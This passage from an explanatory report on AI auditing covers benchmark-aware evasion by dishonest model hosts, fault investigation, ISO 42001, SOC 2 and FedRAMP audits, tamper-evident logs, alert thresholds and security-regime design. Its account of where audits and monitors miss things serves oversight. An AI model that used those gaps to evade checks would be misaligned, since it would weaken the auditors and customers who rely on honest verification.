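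These tests are good at finding honest mistakes, but a dishonest host may recognise a well-known benchmark and answer it with the real model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this evasion, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a similar risk with specially constructed queries. The bank should therefore take its audit prompts from ordinary traffic, after removing personal details, and send them from ordinary accounts at varying times.

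Customers of a closed model have no copy to compare with the service, but they can rely on dated version names in the contract and watch for changes in their own records. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a user of Claude Code, analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls during the problems of spring 2026 and found that the tool had shifted from researching first to editing first. Such an analysis can show that the service has changed, but not whether the provider replaced the model or altered a setting. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a trusted auditor who holds secret verification material and checks the reasoning summaries that users see. That would help only if the provider and its customers could agree on an auditor.

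### Investigating a failure that nobody can reproduce

Suppose a chatbot that should answer in English occasionally switches to Korean halfway through. An engineer sends the same request 100 times and gets 100 normal answers.

Before restarting anything, the company should save the conversation, the manifest, the seed and the server's logs, and take the server out of service with its memory intact, because a restart could remove the only evidence of a faulty chip. The company should also pause unrelated experiments. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic had trouble reproducing the memory bug because of two unrelated changes, one of which hid the bug in most sessions.

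Engineers can estimate how often Korean characters appear in English conversations by running a program that searches the logs and reports the rate by server, chip type, software version and hour. User complaints are a poor measure of the rate because they rise whenever a problem gets publicity, but they are useful for finding examples. OpenAI's Codex team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it.

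To investigate complaints about Codex, its team assigned a group of engineers to think of possible causes and test them one at a time. They ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slight problems on some older machines, and removed those machines. They compared the tokens that several months of software versions had sent to the model and found two extra line breaks, which were harmless. They also found a bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of tokens, which explained the reports of answers switching language and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tibo concludes that no single large fault explained the complaints, which probably came from several smaller problems and changes in how people used the product.

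Where possible, the company should test a suspected cause by randomly splitting requests between two configurations that differ only in that factor. Comparing this week with last week gives weaker evidence, because the users and their questions will also have changed.

**Confirming the fix.** If a fault occurs in 0.25% of sessions, the company needs 1,197 sessions without the fault after a repair to rule out the old rate with 95% confidence. These sessions should resemble the ones where the fault occurred, and a comparison group should run the unrepaired version on test servers at the same time. If the fault has disappeared from both groups, something other than the repair probably removed it.

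Sometimes the company has to act without confirming the cause of a problem. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there anyway. That made sense because the rollback was easy and the same code had already caused trouble on another model. In such cases, the company should record the cause as "suspected" and keep counting occurrences of the symptom so that staff notice if it returns.

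## Collecting evidence and passing an audit

An assessor can credit only what records or tests confirm, so a company can run every control in its register well and still fail an audit. The company has to start collecting records long before the assessor arrives, and each audit scheme requires different ones.

### What the assessors do

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has two stages, which Sigman (2025) describes in *ISO 42001* from experience as an auditor. In stage 1, which usually takes one or two days, the auditor reads the policies and decides whether the company is ready. In stage 2, which takes about one to three weeks, auditors interview staff, watch the processes and gather evidence that the controls operate. In each of the next two years, they return for a shorter surveillance audit that covers only a sample of the annex controls, so a control left out of both samples could go three years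 without being checked again.

A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the auditors. The Indian accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of its clauses in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections". Its auditors can point out a weakness but can't recommend a specific fix, so a company that needs help designing a statistical test has to hire someone else.

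Every auditor on the team must understand AI, and the team as a whole must know all the annex controls. The team must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the relevant part of the management system. The standard's examples of technical expertise are fields such as language processing and uses such as fraud detection, so a company with its own training cluster should ask whether anyone on the team has examined one before.

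It should also check that the certification body is accredited, meaning that a national accreditation body has reviewed its methods and watched it conduct an audit. Sigman recalls an organisation that claimed the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the standard's final draft was out. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* warns of a "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors. The warning comes from a press release by an accredited competitor of those auditors, but checking accreditation takes only a few minutes.

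A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a period of time, so the accountant tests samples from all of it. To test release approvals, for example, the accountant might ask for a list of every release in the period, choose some, and look for a signed approval dated before each one. The report lists any missing approvals as exceptions. A company can't honestly create this evidence afterwards, so it has to keep these records from the first day of the period.

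Level 2 of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry requires an outside auditor, and the alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) suggests what that auditor should check under each control. For secure development, the auditor gets a full inventory of the models that the company built or modified during the audit period and compares it with the logs of training jobs. The auditor chooses a sample only after this comparison, because the company could otherwise leave a problematic model off the list. The auditor also confirms that weights and checkpoints are signed, and that the company retested any model it repaired after an earlier audit.

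Under the guidelines' control on independent audits, auditors should confirm that the scope includes training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. The control doesn't list the evaluation pipeline, so the company should ask the auditors to include it.

**FedRAMP 20x**, a newer route to FedRAMP authorisation, replaces written accounts of individual controls with security indicators that the provider has to keep validating. For each indicator, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* calls for a description of the automated checks, any other checks, and how often each one runs. *Persistent Validation and Assessment* requires the assessor to examine these checks, including the code, pipelines and settings behind them. Unlike ISO's auditors, these assessors may suggest improvements, provided that doing so doesn't compromise the objectivity FedRAMP requires.

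According to *FedRAMP 20X Assessment*, an account of a May 2026 session by the consultancy Elevate, assessors now verify the evidence instead of giving a pass-or-fail verdict. The government agency that wants the service then decides whether to accept the risk. This should suit statistical controls, because an agency can decide whether a 0.2% failure rate is acceptable for its own purpose.

Automated checking suits model behavior, such as refusals, less well than it suits configuration. FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) justified continuous checking partly by the "predictable, repeatable" results of code-driven configuration, and expected such checking to cover most of the assessment for simple cloud services. A program can check an AI service's login rules and network settings this way, but to check refusals it has to run a statistical test on a schedule and report the refusal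 rate.

FedRAMP 20x has a short track record. The pilot open to prioritised AI services ended in March 2026 with 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). Secureframe's *FedRAMP 20x Phase Two*, a vendor's guide, reports that providers had to verify at least 70% of the indicators automatically. Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules, a company with a SOC 2 Type 2 report can use it to apply for Class A, the entry level.

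### What a snapshot misses

Traditional audits rely on what Guo and Tomlinson describe as "point-in-time snapshots", but AI systems change through frequent updates and continued training. Guo and Tomlinson call for automated, real-time logging wherever the system handles data.

Suppose an unapproved model version runs on a server on 10 of the 180 days in an audit period. An assessor who checks one random day has about a 6% chance of finding it. Checking 25 random days, as in a SOC 2 Type 2 examination, raises the chance to about 79%. A program that compares every server's files with the approved list each day will find the problem on the first day, if it works.

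Guo and Tomlinson also want chain-of-custody records that follow data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. A company can record where each dataset came from, who changed it and which training runs used it. Recording its influence on the weights is much harder, because researchers can only estimate how a particular document changed a model. An auditor should probably accept a complete list of the datasets in each run instead.

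For most controls, the company can collect evidence as part of normal operation:

| Control | Continuous record | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Servers load only approved versions | The hash of every model file that a server loads | Any hash that isn't on the approved list |
| Evaluation machines stay offline | The result of a connection attempt before each run and every hour during it | Any successful connection |
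| The chatbot rarely gives harmful answers | Grades for a random sample of 3,000 answers a week | Eight or more harmful answers in a week |
| Logs are complete | The number of test entries sent and received | Any missing entry |

### Logs that reveal tampering

Records from the company's own systems are only useful to an assessor if staff couldn't have quietly changed them. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible:

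1. The logging system gives each entry a number and a time, and includes the hash of the previous entry.
2. If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry.
3. Each day, the company sends the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as the assessor.

An administrator with full access could alter an entry and recalculate every hash after it. The outside copy from step 3 would let the assessor detect this, because the log would no longer produce the hash received that day.

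This method doesn't ensure that the entries are accurate or complete. A faulty sensor can fill an intact log with wrong readings, and an intact log can lack events that nobody recorded. The assessor can look for missing events by comparing records from two systems with different purposes. If the billing system charged customers for 1,000,000 requests in March and the security log has 940,000, someone has to explain the difference.

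### When a control leaves its tolerance

An alert for an exact control is simple, since one successful connection from a machine that should be offline is enough to trigger it. A statistical control produces some failures even when it is working, so the company needs to set a threshold for how many failures trigger an alert.

If the chatbot in the table normally gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time, a weekly sample of 3,000 answers will contain three on average. With the threshold at eight, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every 19 months. If the true rate triples, the alert has about a 68% chance of going off each week. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms, and staff who get one every month tend to stop checking alerts.

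Few companies have such thresholds to copy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, reports that practitioners lack trusted standards, performance baselines and limits on how far results may deviate from those baselines. It mostly documents problems, but a company can deal with several of them fairly well.

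**Drift.** A rise in harmful answers may mean that the system has got worse, or that users are asking different questions. To help tell which, the company can run a fixed set of prompts every week and compare the results with the sample of live answers. If only the live results get worse, the questions have probably changed. If both get worse, the model or the software around it is the more likely cause.

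In live use, the company may not learn the right answers until much later, if ever. In that case, it can have people grade a small random sample of outputs.

One request may pass through a gateway, a model server, two tools and a filter, each with its own log. If the gateway assigns the request an ID and every other component records it, an investigator can find all the log entries for that request and piece them together.

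Continuous evidence collection doesn't require checking every control constantly. A hash comparison takes little compute and can run every few minutes, while grading a sample of responses once a week is reasonable for a low-risk chatbot. A team of expert attackers is expensive, so the company might bring one in after each major change.

Another participant asked how anyone can trust a company's internal compliance monitoring given so many compliance failures. The assessor can test the monitoring by repeating the company's own alarm drills and timing the response. To test the statistical alert, the assessor can slip eight known harmful answers into the week's sample.

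### Three failures or six?

Suppose a developer promises, with 95% confidence, that its model gives harmful answers less than 0.3% of the time. The developer ran 3,000 different prompts once each and found 3 harmful answers. The assessor repeats the test with 3,000 new prompts from the same source and finds 6.

The assessor's failure rate is twice the developer's, but the results don't conflict. If both tests measured the same underlying rate, each of the nine failures was equally likely to fall in either test, like nine coin tosses. The chance of a split at least as uneven as three to six is:

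$$2\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{9}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{9}=\frac{260}{512}\approx 0.51$$

Two honestly run tests with nine failures in total would therefore differ by this much about half the time. By the usual 5% standard, the difference would suggest that something else had changed only if the assessor had found at least 12 failures.

This is weak reassurance, though, because the two results are also compatible with quite a large hidden change. If the assessor had tested a system with a failure rate of 0.3%, three times what the developer measured, there would still have been about an 80% chance of finding fewer than 12 failures.

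A harder problem is whether the model keeps the developer's promise. The answer depends on which runs count:

| Runs that count | Failures allowed | Failures found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's 3,000 | 3 | 3 | Pass |
| The assessor's 3,000 | 3 | 6 | Fail |
| Both together, 6,000 | 10 | 9 | Pass |

The developer and the assessor need to agree, before either knows the results, whether to combine the old and new runs or use only the new ones. Otherwise, the developer will argue for combining them and a cautious assessor will argue against it, both with reasonable arguments.

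Combining the runs is sound only if the developer reported every valid run. If it ran the test four times and submitted only the best result, the combined total is too favourable. A complete, tamper-evident record of test runs would let the assessor check whether any valid runs were left out.

A better protocol would probably have the assessor do 6,000 new runs and allow 10 failures, without counting the developer's test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass about 96% of the time, compared with 65% under the 3,000-run rule, but the assessor would have to do twice as many runs.

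The written protocol should also specify the served version by its hash, the source of the prompts, the grader and its instructions, and the reasons for which either side may void a run. It should state what happens at 12 failures. A sensible response is to compare the two configurations first, then have each side grade the other's saved answers. If they disagree about which answers are harmful, more runs won't settle the dispute.

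### What a certificate means

An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that trained outside auditors examined a company's management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. The auditors reviewed a sample of the evidence, and the company corrected the failures they identified. The certificate therefore has some value, especially to a customer who couldn't have done the same work.

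How much it is worth depends heavily on the scope. Suppose two developers publish these invented descriptions:

- Developer A: "Development, evaluation and operation of language models, including the training clusters at sites 1 and 2."
- Developer B: "Provision of the enterprise chat service."

Both developers can put the same certificate on their websites. Developer A's covers all three kinds of infrastructure, though a customer should ask whether there is a site 3. Developer B's may cover only the serving system, so a customer can't infer from it who can copy checkpoints during training. Developer B might still have the better security, but its certificate isn't evidence of that.

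A management certificate also doesn't certify that a product is safe. Marks on AI products and services fall under separate rules for product certification, although the product assessment can use the management certificate (ISO, 2025). A management certification logo beside a chatbot's name could easily mislead shoppers into thinking the chatbot itself had been certified as safe.

Besides reading the scope, a customer should look up the accreditation and ask for the list of controls the company excluded. The exceptions are usually the most informative part of a SOC 2 report. A report that lists two missed access reviews and describes how the company fixed them may be more reassuring than a report with no exceptions that covers only a tiny system.

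None of these documents shows how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A customer who needs to know that should ask for the test protocol, the results and the model version tested.

### What makes a security regime work

Audits are part of a larger system that determines who writes the rules and what happens to companies that break them. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from seven American security regimes, covering chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified information, defence contractors, health records and payment cards. It identifies four elements that such a regime needs and gives examples of what happened when one was weak.

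The rules on health records cover more than a million organisations. The number of government investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose, and at one point there were only 60 investigators. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch, but would need staff with much rarer skills.

**Security requirements.** An independent review found that the government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and that some plants no longer found it relevant. AI rules would go out of date much faster than guidance for chemical plants.

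The Defense Department at first let contractors vouch for their own compliance. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Many contractors now need an outside assessment.

**Enforcement.** The electricity industry's reliability standards were voluntary for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress made them enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. In most of the regimes, though, officials first give a company time to fix the problem and rarely impose penalties.

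Mitch and colleagues then compare four approaches for AI developers:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government enforcement | High | High, and it covers every developer of high-risk models | Heavy |
| Conditions on government purchases | Medium | Medium, and only among companies that want federal business | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low, because companies can decline to join | Light |
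| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low and uneven | Light |

A government can set conditions on what it buys, but a developer with plenty of other customers can walk away if those conditions are too strict. Industry certification can also be too lenient, because a group that needs members has a reason to keep its standards easy to meet, although its members probably know best which controls are practical.

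These ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues interviewed few current employees of AI companies and lacked the data to determine which regimes produced the best security. They advise choosing a regime based on how dangerous one thinks advanced AI could become. For weights that a hostile state might steal, government enforcement seems the strongest option, because the other three let the most reluctant company opt out. It would still need a regulator with enough technical staff, and lasting political support. The government can no longer enforce the chemical plant regime, because its legal authority expired in 2023.

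A large developer already faces government enforcement under the EU's AI Act, a purchasing condition in FedRAMP, industry certification through the STAR registry, and its own safety framework, which began as self-regulation.

### Do audits reward paperwork?

Many engineers think that audits mainly test how well a company writes documents. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that detailed rules can turn compliance into a "check-the-box" exercise, in which an organisation completes the steps and assumes it is secure. Audits also take time away from other work. An engineer who spends a month collecting screenshots can't spend it fixing problems, and this affects small companies most.

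For example, an auditor who read only the prompts would have passed the evaluation environments that were wrongly online in 2026.

The best argument for outside audits is that companies do worse when nobody checks. Outside checks found that contractors who had vouched for themselves were missing basic safeguards. Health officials also found widespread failures when they began auditing a sample of organisations instead of relying on self-assessments. In both cases, the companies' own paperwork had hidden the problems. This is good evidence that audits find broken rules, but it doesn't show how many thefts or accidents they prevent.

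The reply also works only for audits that include tests, and only if those tests are sound. Merchants that accept payment cards have to pass automated security scans, but researchers found that some approved scanners did not consistently detect known weaknesses, so some merchants received certificates despite serious security holes. An assessor of AI infrastructure can guard against this by planting a few known faults before the audit and checking that the tools find them.
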